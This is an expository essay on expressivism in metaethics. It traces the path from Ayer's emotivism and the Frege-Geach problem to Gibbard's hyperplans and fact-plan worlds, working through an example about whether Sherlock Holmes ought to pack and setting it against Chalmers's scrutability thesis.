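# Expressivism, Gibbard's fact-plan worlds and whether facts alone settle what ought to be done

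## Whether a full description of the facts settles what ought to be done

Expressivism is a theory in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral and other normative judgments are. Expressivists explain the meaning of a sentence such as "Holmes ought to pack" by the state of mind that a speaker expresses with it, and they deny that this state of mind is an ordinary belief about how things are. The American philosopher Allan Gibbard built a formal version of the theory, in which judging what someone ought to do is close to planning. The theory bears on the old question of whether a person who knew all the facts could work out from them alone what anybody ought to do.

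Sherlock Holmes can either pack and leave or stay where he is, and his enemy Moriarty may or may not be coming for him. A reader knows every fact about the two men, including where Moriarty is, what he has in his pockets, how frightened Holmes is, and what would happen if Holmes stayed or left. The reader then asks whether Holmes ought to pack, meaning whether packing is the thing to do all things considered, not whether law or etiquette requires it. Either the answer is already contained in what the reader knows, or the reader still has something to settle that no further fact will settle.

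### What an ideal reasoner could derive

To argue about whether knowing every fact settles what to do, we first have to define "knowing every fact". The philosopher David Chalmers supplied a definition in *Constructing the World* (2012), which revived Rudolf Carnap's 1928 attempt to derive every truth about the world from a description in a tiny vocabulary. Most philosophers think Carnap failed. Chalmers argues that something close to his project can succeed, because ideal reasoning can reach all other truths from a limited class of basic ones. He calls a truth "scrutable" from a base description if an ideal reasoner who had that description could come to know it.

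Chalmers's *Glossary (for Constructing the World)* distinguishes scrutability relations of different strengths. A truth S is inferentially scrutable from a base C if someone who knew C would be in a position to know S. It is conditionally scrutable if she is in a position to know that if C holds then S does, whether or not she knows C. It is a priori scrutable if someone can know the conditional "if C, then S" with justification independent of experience. A priori scrutability is the demanding one, because the reasoner may use no empirical information beyond what the base contains.

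Chalmers calls his candidate for the base PQTI. P is the set of physical truths about particles, laws, and the size, shape and motion of large objects. Q is the set of truths about conscious experience, or what it is like to be a given subject at a given time. T is a single "that's all" clause. I is the set of indexical truths that locate the reasoner, such as "I am this person" and "now is this moment".

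The base, meaning the description of the facts that the reasoner starts from, must not already include what the reasoner is supposed to derive. Chalmers makes this point about the word "water" in *Concepts and the Scrutability of Truth*. A description that lets somebody work out what "water" refers to is interesting only if it avoids that word and closely related ones, and instead describes the stuff's appearance, behaviour and composition. Likewise, the Holmes example is a fair test only if the base leaves out "ought", "reason to" and similar terms.

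Chalmers makes the reasoner ideal because ordinary people make mistakes. Someone may get 68 + 57 wrong even though she could get it right with enough time and care. He sets such limits aside so that a failure of scrutability is never just a failure of memory or arithmetic.

Chalmers imagines a machine called the Cosmoscope. *Review of David Chalmers's Constructing the World* (deRosset, 2015) says that it can map the matter and energy in any region of space and time at any scale, and can give its user an imaginative experience just like the one any chosen subject has at any chosen moment. It also calculates what would follow, by the laws of nature, from physical conditions that never occurred, and it marks the user's own place and time. With a Cosmoscope, the reader can follow Moriarty's train, feel Holmes's fear, and compare what would happen that evening if Holmes packed with what would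 happen if he stayed. The machine can answer most questions a detective would ask.

The base needs T because P, Q and I leave some truths unsettled, such as the truth that there are no ghosts. The machine shows no ghosts, but ghosts are neither physical nor phenomenal, so their absence from the display does not prove that there are none. Chalmers calls a truth positive if adding more things to the world could not make it false. In the version he uses, T is the claim that P, Q and I together entail every positive truth a priori. The ideal reasoner sees that they do not entail the positive claim "There are ghosts", and concludes from T that there are none.

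deRosset accepts that the Cosmoscope makes a plausible case for conditional scrutability and doubts that it takes us all the way to a priori scrutability. Suppose that temperature is, as a matter of meaning, whatever best plays a certain causal role. Molecular motion plays it well. But the base does not clearly exclude some hidden fluid that plays it better, and T is no help, because a claim about the *best* player of a role does not behave like a claim about ghosts: one can add things to a world and make it false, and one can also add things and make its denial false. The scientists who identified temperature with molecular motion preferred simple explanations, and deRosset finds Chalmers's attempt to get the required simplicity out of PQTI inadequate. This is a serious worry about the thesis in general. It is not the worry about Holmes. One can hand the reader every scientific truth free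 of charge, temperature included, and the question whether Holmes ought to pack looks no closer to an answer.

### Beliefs and the worlds they rule out

Philosophers often model what a person believes with possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things might be, and to believe something is to rule out the worlds in which it is false. *Expressivism by force* (Yalcin 2016) describes Robert Stalnaker's 1978 version for conversation, in which the speakers share a set of worlds that they still leave open. When one of them says "It's raining" and nobody objects, they remove the worlds without rain from the set.

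The model also explains why some arguments are valid. Ignore everything about Moriarty except whether he is coming and whether he knows Holmes's address. That leaves four worlds:

- w1: he is coming and knows the address
- w2: he is coming and does not know it
- w3: he is not coming and knows it
- w4: he is not coming and does not know it

Somebody who accepts "If Moriarty is coming, he knows the address" rules out only w2. (The "if" here is the material conditional, which is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false.) Somebody who accepts "Moriarty is coming" rules out w3 and w4. Accepting both leaves only w1, where he knows the address. The conclusion rules out no world that the premises had not already ruled out, which is what makes the argument valid. Logicians call the inference from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q" modus ponens.

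The reader with the Cosmoscope has ruled out every world but one, and he knows his own place in it. So which worlds does "Holmes ought to pack" rule out?

### A description or an attitude

On one account, the sentence "Holmes ought to pack" describes packing as having a certain feature, perhaps that it would bring about the most happiness or best serve what Holmes wants. The sentence then rules out the worlds in which packing lacks that feature, just as the sentence about the address rules out w2 and w4. To tell whether Holmes ought to pack, the reader only has to check whether packing has the feature in the one remaining world.

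A. J. Ayer argued in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936) that every definition of this kind fails. If "right" meant "productive of the greatest happiness", then anyone who called an act wrong while granting that it would produce the greatest happiness would contradict himself. Such a person may be mistaken, but he does not contradict himself. Ayer used the same argument against defining "right" as "approved of by most people" or "approved of by me". In the second case, a person can admit without contradiction that he sometimes approves of what is wrong.

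Ayer's argument works against definitions, but scrutability does not depend on definitions. As Polger stresses in his review of Chalmers's book, the ideal reasoner may be able to know the further truths a priori even when no definition connects them to the base. Chalmers's favourite illustration is the word "knows". A man glances at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. His belief is true and he has a decent reason for it, yet almost everyone who hears the story judges that he does not *know* the time, even without a definition of knowledge that would yield that verdict. Ayer's argument does not rule out that "ought" works the same way.

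Gibbard (2007) observes in *Thinking How to Live with Each Other* that two people could agree on all the facts of empirical science and still disagree over whether pleasure is the only thing worth wanting for its own sake, as the Victorian moralist Henry Sidgwick believed. The one who is wrong need not be ignorant of nature, confused about the concepts or bad at logic. Gibbard uses this point in laying out the case for moral intuition, another descriptive account. If we have moral knowledge at all, it must have some further source, and the only candidate seems to be a power to apprehend basic moral truths without the senses. Somebody with that power could use it on the Cosmoscope's display. Her knowledge would not come from experience, so it could count as a priori, and "Holmes ought to pack" could be scrutable. Normative truths could therefore be scrutable from the facts even if they don't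 follow from the facts and definitions alone. Chalmers includes normative truths in his list of hard cases, with a question mark.

Ayer rejected appeals to intuition because what seems certain to one person may seem doubtful or false to another. Without a test for choosing between them, a claim to "know" that an act is wrong only describes the claimant's state of mind. He proposed that it was a mistake to search for an extra feature that makes an act wrong, because calling the act wrong does not ascribe one. On his view, if I say "You acted wrongly in stealing that money", I state nothing beyond "You stole that money". The word "wrongly" shows my disapproval, as a tone of horror or a row of exclamation marks would. This view, called emotivism, is the ancestor of expressivism.

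Ayer distinguished emotivism from the view that moral statements are *about* the speaker's feelings. A person who says "I am bored" makes a statement, which may be a lie, but he can also express boredom by yawning through a conversation about the weather, without asserting anything about being bored. Ayer thought moral language expresses feelings in this second way. If Watson says that Holmes ought to pack, he expresses his approval of packing rather than reporting it, which would be a claim the Cosmoscope could check. His sentence rules out no worlds, and a reader who has narrowed the possibilities to a single world may still be undecided about packing.

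On Ayer's theory, if one man calls thrift a virtue and another calls it a vice, they do not contradict each other, because neither has asserted anything. G. E. Moore had used such disputes as evidence against theories on which each man merely describes his own feelings. Ayer admitted that the objection, if it worked, would also work against his own theory, but he replied that people never really dispute about values. He thought they argue about motives and consequences, hoping that agreement on the facts will bring agreement in feeling. When it doesn't, he wrote, "we finally resort to mere abuse." This reply seems to dismiss disputes about values too quickly. Even when their Cosmoscopes give them all the facts, Watson and Holmes can still disagree about packing, and one of them has to give way before the cab leaves.

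A year later Charles Stevenson, in *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937), took disagreement more seriously and set three conditions for any account of "good". People must be able to disagree sensibly about whether something is good. Goodness must have what he called magnetism, so that a person who recognises a thing as good thereby becomes more inclined to act in its favour. And science alone must not be able to discover goodness. Defining "good" as "most people approve of it" fails on magnetism, since one can note what the majority likes without feeling drawn to it, and it also makes ethics a matter of counting votes.

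Stevenson proposed that ethical judgments mainly serve to change people's interests, whereas older theories took them to describe those interests. He compared the difference to that between describing a desert and irrigating it. In his example, a munitions maker declares that war is good. If the man meant only that he approved of war, he would not need to raise his voice, since everybody would believe him at once. If he meant that most people approve, a poll could refute him. But if he found that few people agreed, he might insist even harder, because there would be more minds to change.

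Magnetism is the condition that has remained influential the longest. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, argues that even full knowledge of the normative properties of one's options can leave open what to do, because a deliberator can still ask whether to consult those properties at all. He thinks the only people who escape this difficulty are those noncognitivists, who deny that normative judgments are beliefs, who also identify the question "what ought I to do?" with "what to do?". A description, however rich, is one more thing to take into account. This is a strong consideration in favour of an attitude account of "Holmes ought to pack", and a better one than Ayer's argument about contradictions.

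### The Frege-Geach problem

Kalderon (2007) points out in *Moral Fictionalism, the Frege-Geach Problem, and Reasonable Inference* that standard noncognitivism combines logically distinct claims: that a moral judgment is an attitude more like desire than belief, that moral utterances express this attitude, and that such utterances therefore have no moral subject matter to get right or wrong. The most serious problem for Ayer and Stevenson comes from using the expression of attitudes to explain what moral words mean.

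The logician Gottlob Frege distinguished the content of a sentence from the force with which someone utters it. "Moriarty is coming" and "Is Moriarty coming?" have the same content, which the speaker asserts in the first and asks about in the second. Peter Geach built on this distinction in *Assertion* (1965), which opens with the remark that a thought may have the same content whether or not anyone assents to it. Meacham (2023) notes in *The Frege-Geach Problem (wonkish)* that a short section near the end of Geach's paper is directed at the theory that calling a kind of act "bad" is not describing it.

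Here is the difficulty in terms of the running example. Watson reasons:

1. Holmes ought to pack.
2. If Holmes ought to pack, then Watson ought to pack.
3. So Watson ought to pack.

This is a valid argument by modus ponens. When Watson sincerely utters line 1, he expresses an attitude in favour of Holmes's packing, which fits emotivism. The same words in the "if" clause of line 2 express no such attitude. Someone who thinks that Holmes should stay put can accept line 2, and may even use it to argue that Holmes should stay, on the ground that it would be absurd for Watson to have to pack.

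"Ought" must contribute the same meaning to lines 1 and 2, because Watson's argument does not equivocate. That meaning cannot be the act of expressing approval, since nobody performs that act in line 2. If the meaning of "Holmes ought to pack" were just its use to express approval, the words would mean one thing in line 1 and something else, or nothing, in line 2. Watson's argument would then fail in the same way as this one: Holmes is at the bank; if he is at the bank, his feet are wet; so his feet are wet. If "bank" means a building in the first premise and the side of a river in the second, the conclusion does not follow.

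The same thing happens outside conditionals. Someone who says "It is not the case that Holmes ought to pack" does not express approval of packing, and he need not disapprove of it either, since he may think that packing and staying are both fine. Asking a question does not express approval either. The reader with the Cosmoscope can sensibly ask whether Holmes ought to pack before having any attitude to express.

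None of this is a problem for a descriptive account. If "Holmes ought to pack" stands for a set of worlds, it stands for the same set in both premises, and the conclusion follows by elimination, as it did with Moriarty and the address. Emotivists have no comparable explanation. By the textbook definition, an argument is valid if its premises cannot be true while its conclusion is false, and Ayer denied that moral judgments are true or false at all.

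Yet Ayer relied on moral inference himself. In his account of moral argument, consistency requires people to react to particular cases in line with their moral principles. If someone condemns all acts of some type and learns that this act is of that type, he has to condemn it too. That seems right, but Ayer has no explanation for why the person has to. Yawning at one lecture and listening keenly to another just like it is odd, but it isn't logically inconsistent.

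Stevenson was better placed than Ayer to reply, because he had separated a word's meaning from its "dynamic" use, which is its use on a given occasion to vent feelings or move people. He took meaning to be a word's lasting tendency to go with certain psychological causes and effects. A tendency can persist without being triggered, as a glass stays brittle while nobody drops it. He could therefore say that "ought" keeps its meaning inside an "if" clause although it moves no one there. This gives the word a constant meaning, but it does not give the meaning of the whole conditional or explain why somebody who accepts lines 1 and 2 and rejects line 3 has made a mistake, when he seems only to have an unusual mixture of tendencies.

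Woods, in *The Frege-Geach Problem*, calls the Frege–Geach problem perhaps the most prominent challenge to emotivism and its successors. Charlow (2013), in *The problem with the Frege–Geach problem*, claimed to resolve it with tools from the study of imperatives. Bex-Priestley and Gamester (2023), in *Sidestepping the Frege–Geach Problem*, recommended that expressivists avoid the problem instead. Yalcin traces it to the decision to explain normative meaning by a special kind of speech act. People perform speech acts with whole utterances, so a theory of this kind does not account for the clauses within them. He thinks expressivists do better to start from how normative talk changes the state of a conversation, and for that he builds on Gibbard's hyperplans, complete contingency plans for every situation of choice.

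Mixed sentences make this demand harder for any such theory to meet. "If Moriarty is coming, Holmes ought to pack" has a factual clause and a normative one. Together with the fact that Moriarty is coming, it entails "Holmes ought to pack". A belief about Moriarty's movements therefore has to combine with whatever the conditional expresses to produce a practical attitude, by the same modus ponens that applies to purely factual sentences. A theory with one logic for beliefs and another for attitudes could not explain this inference.

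The scrutability thesis, applied to Holmes, is also a mixed sentence. "Holmes ought to pack" is a priori scrutable if and only if the conditional "If PQTI, then Holmes ought to pack" is a priori, and in that conditional "Holmes ought to pack" is only the part after "then". Someone who doesn't believe PQTI can accept the whole conditional without approving of Holmes's packing. An expressivist who wants to deny that the facts settle the matter must first explain what this conditional means. That requires explaining what "Holmes ought to pack" contributes to a longer sentence, if not a set of worlds, and how that contribution combines with ordinary factual content so that accepting the premises of Watson's argument while rejecting its conclusion is a real inconsistency.

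## Gibbard's model of normative judgment, from systems of norms to hyperplans, 1986 to 2003

A possible world settles whether Moriarty is coming but, if expressivists are right, not whether Holmes ought to pack. In that case, what "Holmes ought to pack" contributes to a longer sentence cannot be a set of worlds. Gibbard proposed pairing each world with a second item, so that the two together settle what Holmes ought to do. In a 1986 paper and in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), the second item was a complete system of norms, which classifies every option in every possible situation as required, optional or forbidden. He called each such pair a factual-normative world.

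The central word of the 1990 book is "rational". On Gibbard's account, somebody who calls packing rational expresses acceptance of norms that permit it. He does not report that he accepts them, just as Ayer's speaker does not report his disapproval. This account covers only simple cases, in which a speaker flatly calls an action rational or denies that it is. It gives the word no meaning inside an "if" clause, so it faces the Frege–Geach problem again.

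"Packing is rational" holds at a pair of a world and a system of norms if those norms permit packing in the situation Holmes faces in that world. People can see what a system of norms permits without accepting it. An atheist, for example, can correctly say what a monastery's rule forbids. So the sentence holds or fails at each pair regardless of the speaker's attitude, and longer sentences can get their values from their parts in the ordinary way.

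Railton (1992), in *Nonfactualism about normative discourse*, described Gibbard's semantics as a nonstandard theory that mimics the standard one and fits with it. Gibbard imitates the standard theory deliberately, because it already explains why modus ponens is valid. Railton thought one drawback was that the theory would split terms such as "good" and "reason for action" into two concepts each, because people use them in explanations as well as in verdicts.

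### From norms to plans

*Thinking How to Live* (2003) keeps the pairs but replaces the norms with plans. Yalcin (2022), in *Modeling with Hyperplans*, treats the hyperplan as having evolved from the complete system of norms. The logic hardly changes, since norms and plans both sort options, but the second half of the pair now represents a more familiar state of mind. Gibbard had to explain to his readers what it is to accept a system of norms, while everyone already makes plans.

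Plans also have to be consistent in a way that likes and dislikes do not. Holmes can, without being illogical, want to catch the five o'clock train and also want to be by his fire at five. But if he *plans* to do both, he has to give up one plan. An expressivist who wants a logic for "ought" needs an attitude with this feature, and Ayer's disapproval did not obviously have it.

The change also helps explain what Stevenson called magnetism, the pull that a judgment of value has on the person who makes it. As MacFarlane points out in *Vagueness as Indecision*, a normative realist thinks Holmes judges that he ought to pack when he recognises the truth of some proposition, and must then explain why recognising it should lead him to plan on packing. Gibbard has no such link to explain, because he takes judging that one ought to pack now to be having a plan to pack.

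Some philosophers think this ties judgment to motivation too tightly. Schroeder (2022), in *Convergence in Plan*, observes that on the 1990 theory no one can think stealing wrong without being in a state that would motivate them not to steal. He doubts that anyone can defend so strong a claim, given how differently moral judgments move different people. The 2003 model has the same problem. It can explain a smoker who says she ought to stop and then lights another cigarette, because people often make plans and fail to carry them out. It has more trouble with a smoker who says this sincerely, year after year, and has never felt at all motivated to stop. Gibbard has to say either that she has a plan that has no effect on her, or that she doesn't mean what she says.

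Gibbard has conceded that the word "planning" can mislead. He told Marshall, in the interview *thinking how to live*, that he also speaks of planning what to believe, although nobody can believe things at will. He replies that nobody can intend at will either, and that planning what to believe is related to believing as planning what to do is related to forming an immediate intention to do it. He needs this wide sense of planning because he wants one account for many normative words. In Gibbard (2009), *Concepts of Concepts as Normative*, he adopts A. C. Ewing's single basic notion of warrant and builds the others from it. An admirable act is one that warrants admiration, and a credible claim is one that warrants belief. "Moriarty's nerve is admirable" therefore expresses something like a plan to admire it.

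Gibbard does not define "ought" in factual terms. He gives Marshall the example of a hot stove. Someone can know all about burns and still want to touch the stove tomorrow without contradiction. Touching it is clearly not the thing to do, and a person who says so expresses a clear plan not to touch it. Facts about stoves matter a great deal to that plan, but their relation to it isn't a logical one.

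### Complete contingency plans

Ordinary plans have gaps. MacFarlane's traveller plans to go to Berlin but has not decided between the train and the bus. Even if she has chosen a particular bus, she has probably not decided which foot to put on the step first, and she has certainly made no plan for waking up with magical powers. Gibbard represents her planning by the set of complete plans it leaves open, just as a set of worlds can represent her incomplete beliefs.

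A complete plan of this kind is a hyperplan. It covers every conceivable occasion for choice, and for every option on each occasion it involves "either rejecting the alternative or rejecting rejecting it", in Gibbard's words as quoted by Yalcin. Rejecting an option means ruling it out, while rejecting its rejection means permitting it. Formally, a hyperplan is a function that takes the set of options open in a situation and returns the subset that it permits. This subset always has at least one member, because someone who has to act cannot follow a plan that forbids every option.

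Permitting an option is different from having no view on it. Suppose two passengers come to a pair of identical ticket windows. One sees that it makes no difference which he uses, permits both, and goes left. The other goes left without having thought about it. They act alike but are in different planning states. If the second passenger now rules out the right-hand window, she only fills a gap in her plans, whereas the first would be changing his mind, because he had already refused to rule it out. As MacFarlane reports the view, a more settled state does not disagree with the less settled state it grew out of, and two planning states are incompatible only if they give different verdicts on the same contingency.

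A hyperplanner, an imaginary person whose plans are complete, is never undecided but can be indifferent, because a hyperplan can permit both doing a thing and not doing it. Yalcin makes this point to correct a misreading by Mark Schroeder, who wrote in 2008 that a hyperplanner is always decided either to do a thing or not to do it. Packing is "the thing to do" only when the hyperplan permits packing and nothing else.

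The world in the pair also needs a place marked in it, because Holmes could have a complete description of the world, including a hunted detective and his pursuer, and not know that he is the detective. Gibbard takes these marked worlds from David Lewis's work on belief, and they serve the same purpose as indexical truths in Chalmers's base. A marked world and a hyperplan together make a fact-plan world. A person whose opinions had narrowed to a single fact-plan world would be in what Gibbard calls a hyperstate. Morton, in *Gibbard's Principle of Commitment*, explains a hyperstate as a consistent extension of someone's present state of mind that includes a belief about every question of fact and a plan for every contingency.

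### Planning for other people

On Gibbard's account, when Watson says "Holmes ought to pack", he expresses a plan for the situation of being Holmes. People can have plans for situations they will never be in. In Yalcin's example, a person who knows that he is not Obama may still have a view about what to do if faced with Obama's options. Gibbard's own examples cover belief as well as action. We are warranted in believing the theory of natural selection, but David Hume, who died long before Darwin published it, would not have been. Somebody who says this expresses, roughly, a plan to believe the theory if they have our evidence and not if they have Hume's.

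Gibbard's 2009 lecture explains what it means to plan to be someone else, using the example of Pierre, who speaks only French. The planner imagines that she is about to become Pierre, with all his properties, and decides now what to do or believe when that happens. Watson likewise imagines that he is about to become Holmes, with Holmes's enemy and information and without his own medical training, and decides what to do then. The scenario is fanciful, but people do something close to it whenever they tell a friend what they would do in his place.

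Ayars (2021), in *Deciding for Others*, proposes a different expressivist account, on which judging that someone should do something consists in deciding that they do it. Her theory is close to Gibbard's for first-person judgments but differs for judgments about others. On her account, when Watson judges that Holmes should pack, he is deciding that Holmes pack, and he doesn't need to imagine being Holmes.

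Gibbard's odder version has an advantage in at least one kind of case. Suppose Holmes and a stranger, both running for their lives, reach the last seat on the train from opposite ends of the carriage. Watson may think each of them ought to take it. On Gibbard's account, Watson has a plan for being Holmes and a plan for being the stranger, and a single hyperplan can contain both because they cover different situations. A decision that both men take the seat, however, could not be carried out, so a theory like Ayars's would need to explain why Watson is not being incoherent.

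### The eighteen fact-plan worlds

If the packing example is simplified so that the only fact that varies is whether Moriarty is coming, there are two worlds, and in each Holmes can pack or stay. For each of these two situations, a hyperplan can permit packing only, staying only, or either, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 hyperplans. Pairing each hyperplan with each world gives 18 fact-plan worlds.

Each row of the table is a hyperplan, and the last four columns give the values of two sentences in the world where Moriarty is coming and in the world where he is not. The conditional is "If Moriarty is coming, packing is the thing to do", with "if" again read as the material conditional.

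| Hyperplan | Permits if he is coming | Permits if he is not | "Packing is the thing to do", he is coming | "Packing is the thing to do", he is not | Conditional, he is coming | Conditional, he is not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | pack | pack | true | true | true | true |
| h2 | pack | stay | true | false | true | true |
| h3 | pack | either | true | false | true | true |
| h4 | stay | pack | false | true | false | true |
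| h5 | stay | stay | false | false | false | true |
| h6 | stay | either | false | false | false | true |
| h7 | either | pack | false | true | false | true |
| h8 | either | stay | false | false | false | true |
| h9 | either | either | false | false | false | true |

"Moriarty is coming" holds in 9 of the 18 pairs, since the hyperplan makes no difference to it. "Packing is the thing to do" holds in 6 pairs, "Staying is the thing to do" holds in another 6, and in the remaining 6 Holmes may do either. The conditional holds in 12 pairs, which are the 9 in which Moriarty is not coming and the 3 in which he is coming and the hyperplan permits only packing.

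The table assumes that Holmes can tell whether Moriarty is coming. MacFarlane points out that Gibbard individuates situations by how things are from the agent's point of view, so a hyperplan cannot give Holmes different instructions for cases he cannot tell apart. If Holmes cannot tell whether Moriarty is coming, there is only one situation to plan for. That leaves three hyperplans and six pairs. It also excludes the plan "pack if he is coming, stay if he isn't", which is reasonable, since Holmes could not carry it out. The inference is still valid, because "Moriarty is coming" holds in three pairs, the conditional holds in four, and packing is the thing to do in the one pair where both hold.

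### How judgments rule out pairs

On the older picture, a belief rules out worlds, but in Gibbard's model every judgment rules out fact-plan worlds, each of which pairs a world with a hyperplan. According to MacFarlane, a pair stays in the content of a state of mind if a fully decided person who had settled on that world and that hyperplan would not disagree with the state. Anyone who has settled on the world where Moriarty isn't coming disagrees with Watson's belief that he is, whatever that person plans, so the belief rules out all nine pairs containing that world.

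A pure contingency plan, by contrast, rules out hyperplans but no worlds. If Watson decides that Holmes is to pack and do nothing else in the event that Moriarty comes, he rules out hyperplans h4 to h9 in both worlds. Six pairs remain, and the decision leaves open whether Moriarty is coming.

The judgment that packing is the thing to do is plan-laden, but it also depends on the facts. It allows h2, the plan to pack if Moriarty is coming and otherwise stay, in the world where he is coming, but rules out h2 in the world where he is not. So people can reach the same verdict from different combinations of belief and plan. Gibbard illustrates this to Marshall with the sentence "Slavery was bad", which is consistent with opposing suffering and believing that slavery caused it, and equally with opposing unprofitability and believing that slavery was unprofitable.

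He uses the same example to show how a verdict can be part of an explanation. Historians may say that slavery aroused such fierce opposition because it was so bad. On Gibbard's account, the sentence can explain something because hearers take the relevant attitude for granted, here presumably opposition to suffering, and combine it with a causal belief about what slavery did. This partly answers Railton's worry about words with both explanatory and normative uses, since "bad" keeps one meaning and hearers use the attitude they all share to identify the cause. The account works less well where hearers do not share an attitude, because they will not agree on which cause the speaker is citing.

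The mixed conditional "If Moriarty is coming, packing is the thing to do" rules out the six pairs that combine his coming with a hyperplan that permits staying in that case. Both worlds remain open, and so do all nine hyperplans, because each hyperplan is still paired with the world where Moriarty is not coming. MacFarlane uses a sentence of the same form, "Either Moriarty is not near or I ought to pack now", against an earlier proposal of Yalcin's, which represented the shared assumptions of a conversation by one set of worlds and a separate set of hyperplans. In the packing example, accepting the conditional removes six pairs but would leave both of Yalcin's sets unchanged, so his model would not represent the change.

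The material conditional is weaker than the contingency plan. Someone who is certain that Moriarty is in prison can accept the conditional for that reason alone, without any plan for what to do if he gets out. But anyone with the contingency plan has to accept the conditional, because the plan leaves only six pairs and the conditional holds in all of them. English speakers probably often mean the contingency plan when they say "If he's coming, you ought to pack". The choice of reading doesn't affect the inference to the conclusion, because adding that Moriarty is coming leaves the same three pairs either way.

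Those three pairs resolve the question about mixed inference. Once Watson accepts that Moriarty is coming, only the nine pairs containing the world where Moriarty is coming remain. Once he also accepts the conditional, only the three that combine that world with h1, h2 or h3 remain, and packing is the thing to do in all three. The two premises together already rule out all 12 pairs that the conclusion rules out. In MacFarlane's general definitions, one content entails another when every pair in the first is also in the second, and two contents are incompatible when no pair belongs to both. A belief and a plan-laden judgment can therefore yield another plan-laden judgment by the same process of elimination used for Moriarty and the address.

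Watson's original argument had a normative sentence in the "if" clause: Holmes ought to pack; if Holmes ought to pack, then Watson ought to pack; so Watson ought to pack. The factual questions can stay fixed here, which leaves one world. The plans for being Holmes and for being Watson vary, with three possibilities for each, so there are again nine hyperplans. The first premise leaves three of them. The second rules out only the two in which Holmes must pack and Watson may stay, leaving seven. The only hyperplan in both sets is the one that permits only packing for each man, and it makes the conclusion true.

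The second premise expresses no plan for Holmes to pack. A friend who thinks that Holmes should stay has narrowed the nine hyperplans to the three that permit Holmes only to stay. The conditional holds in all three, so he can accept it without changing his plans. "Holmes ought to pack" still contributes the same set to both premises, the set of pairs in which the hyperplan permits Holmes only to pack. Watson uses this set in the first premise to say which pairs he leaves open and in the second to help define a larger set, and emotivists had nothing that could serve both purposes.

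Someone may still object that this is not validity in the textbook sense, which is a matter of truth. In 1990 Gibbard himself denied that normative claims are true or false, though he later dropped this denial. Schroeder sketches how an expressivist could get from this kind of validity to the textbook kind. Expressivist meanings do not directly guarantee that a claim is true, but they can guarantee that every rational thinker is committed to accepting it, or at least to not denying it. Schroeder thinks that, with care, one could extend Gibbard's system to prove this about the claim that no argument by modus ponens has true premises and an untrue conclusion. Since we are rational thinkers too, we are committed to that claim and may assert it, and with it the argument's validity in the textbook sense. This last step depends on an expressivist being entitled to use "true" of normative sentences,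 which is a question about quasi-realism and not about the table.

Critics have often granted Gibbard this much. Daskal's *Plan-Based Expressivism and Innocent Mistakes* (2009) accepts that expressivists such as Gibbard and Simon Blackburn have successfully answered the objections from embedded contexts, and instead attacks plan-based expressivism over the objectivity of normative judgments. Others, from 2001 onwards, have replied that sorting pairs into sets does not explain why the attitudes themselves conflict. The count of pairs is compatible with both opinions, since it determines which sentences follow from which provided that rejecting an option and permitting it really are inconsistent states of mind.

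### Normative sentences and open formulas

Yalcin makes the model look much less exotic by comparing it to elementary logic. Logicians distinguish closed sentences, such as "Everyone is a doctor", from open formulas, such as "x is a doctor". An open formula has no truth value until we assign a value to its variable, so its truth depends on that assignment as well as on the world. For example, "x is a doctor" is true if x stands for Watson and false if x stands for Holmes.

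Yalcin's version of the theory gives every sentence a truth value relative to a list of items that includes a possible world, an assignment to the variables, and a hyperplan. Normative sentences are the ones whose truth value can change with the hyperplan, so "Packing is the thing to do" is normative and "Moriarty is coming" is not. Both kinds of sentence belong to the same formal type, so "and", "not" and "if" apply to normative sentences without any special rules.

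Yalcin argues that two kinds of sentence can really differ and still occur in the same positions within larger sentences. Nobody thinks that open formulas raise a Frege–Geach problem, for example. "If x is a doctor, then Moriarty is coming" combines an open formula with a closed sentence and is perfectly intelligible, although "x is a doctor" makes no statement by itself. His argument is a good answer to anyone who suspected that mixed sentences must be nonsense for an expressivist.

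He cautions that a sentence can contain a free variable and still be true on every assignment, as "x is a doctor or x is not a doctor" is. The same applies to normative language. "Either packing is the thing to do or it is not" contains a normative phrase but holds at all 18 pairs, so accepting it requires no plan. One therefore cannot recognise a plan-laden judgment just by looking for the word "ought".

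The comparison also helps show what is special about expressivism. For an ordinary factual sentence, the speaker's situation supplies one world, the actual one, and the sentence is true as uttered if it is true in that world. MacFarlane notes that the situation does not in general supply one hyperplan in the same way, because the speaker's state of mind is compatible with many. His theory therefore assigns a plan-sensitive sentence a set of pairs and no plain truth value in its context.

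That set is still useful in conversation. On the simplest rule Yalcin considers, Stalnaker's model still applies, with pairs in place of worlds. If Watson says "Packing is the thing to do" and Holmes accepts it, they have moved towards agreement on what to do, and possibly on the facts.

But the parallel fails in one respect, which is belief. People believe that they ought to pack, and the expressivist has to explain what state of mind that is, which the formal semantics cannot do. A logician never has to explain what it would be to *believe* "x is a doctor", because no one believes open formulas.

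### What the model leaves unexplained

Gibbard told Marshall that an expressivist may not describe the state of mind that "wrong" expresses merely as the belief that something is wrong, because the explanation would then be uninformative. Yalcin reports a suspicion that hyperplans break this rule. They are a new basic element in the theory, and Gibbard introduces them by describing a completely decided agent. If that is all one can say about them, the theory models normative states of mind using a primitive notion of normative states of mind, which is rather circular. Possible worlds are less open to this objection, since philosophers have other uses for them and some independent grasp of what they are.

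Yalcin replies in two stages, first building hyperplans from materials the theory already has. An option, such as packing, is the set of centred worlds (worlds with a marked place) in which the agent at that place takes it. A hyperplan is a function from sets of options to subsets of those sets. The construction uses only possible worlds and set theory, so one can follow it without understanding "ought".

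The construction defines a hyperplan but leaves open what makes one set of pairs rather than another the right description of Holmes's state of mind as he paces his sitting room. Yalcin calls this the foundational question and observes that every formal model of belief faces one like it. He models his answer on Lewis's treatment of belief, favouring a broadly functionalist view on which the identity of a mental state depends on its role in the agent's mental life and behaviour. He presents this as a departure from the answer Gibbard seems to prefer.

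In his 2022 paper, he starts from decision theorists' model of an agent, which has one component for how she takes the world to be and another for what she prefers. He then asks what must be added to the model for "Holmes thinks he ought to pack" to be true. A realist would add nothing and would check whether Holmes ought to pack in every world compatible with his beliefs, while the expressivist adds hyperplans.

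Yalcin also warns against expecting ordinary words to match the components of the model one to one. A man may want to sue the owner of the dog that bit him, even though no dog bit him in the situations he would like best. His wanting to sue depends on both his preferences and his beliefs. Similarly, "Holmes thinks he ought to pack" may describe a feature of both Holmes's beliefs and his plans in combination, even though its grammar is that of a plain belief report. Yalcin remarks that philosophers do not all agree on how Gibbard's system is meant to work, and this is one of the points that the formal definitions do not settle.

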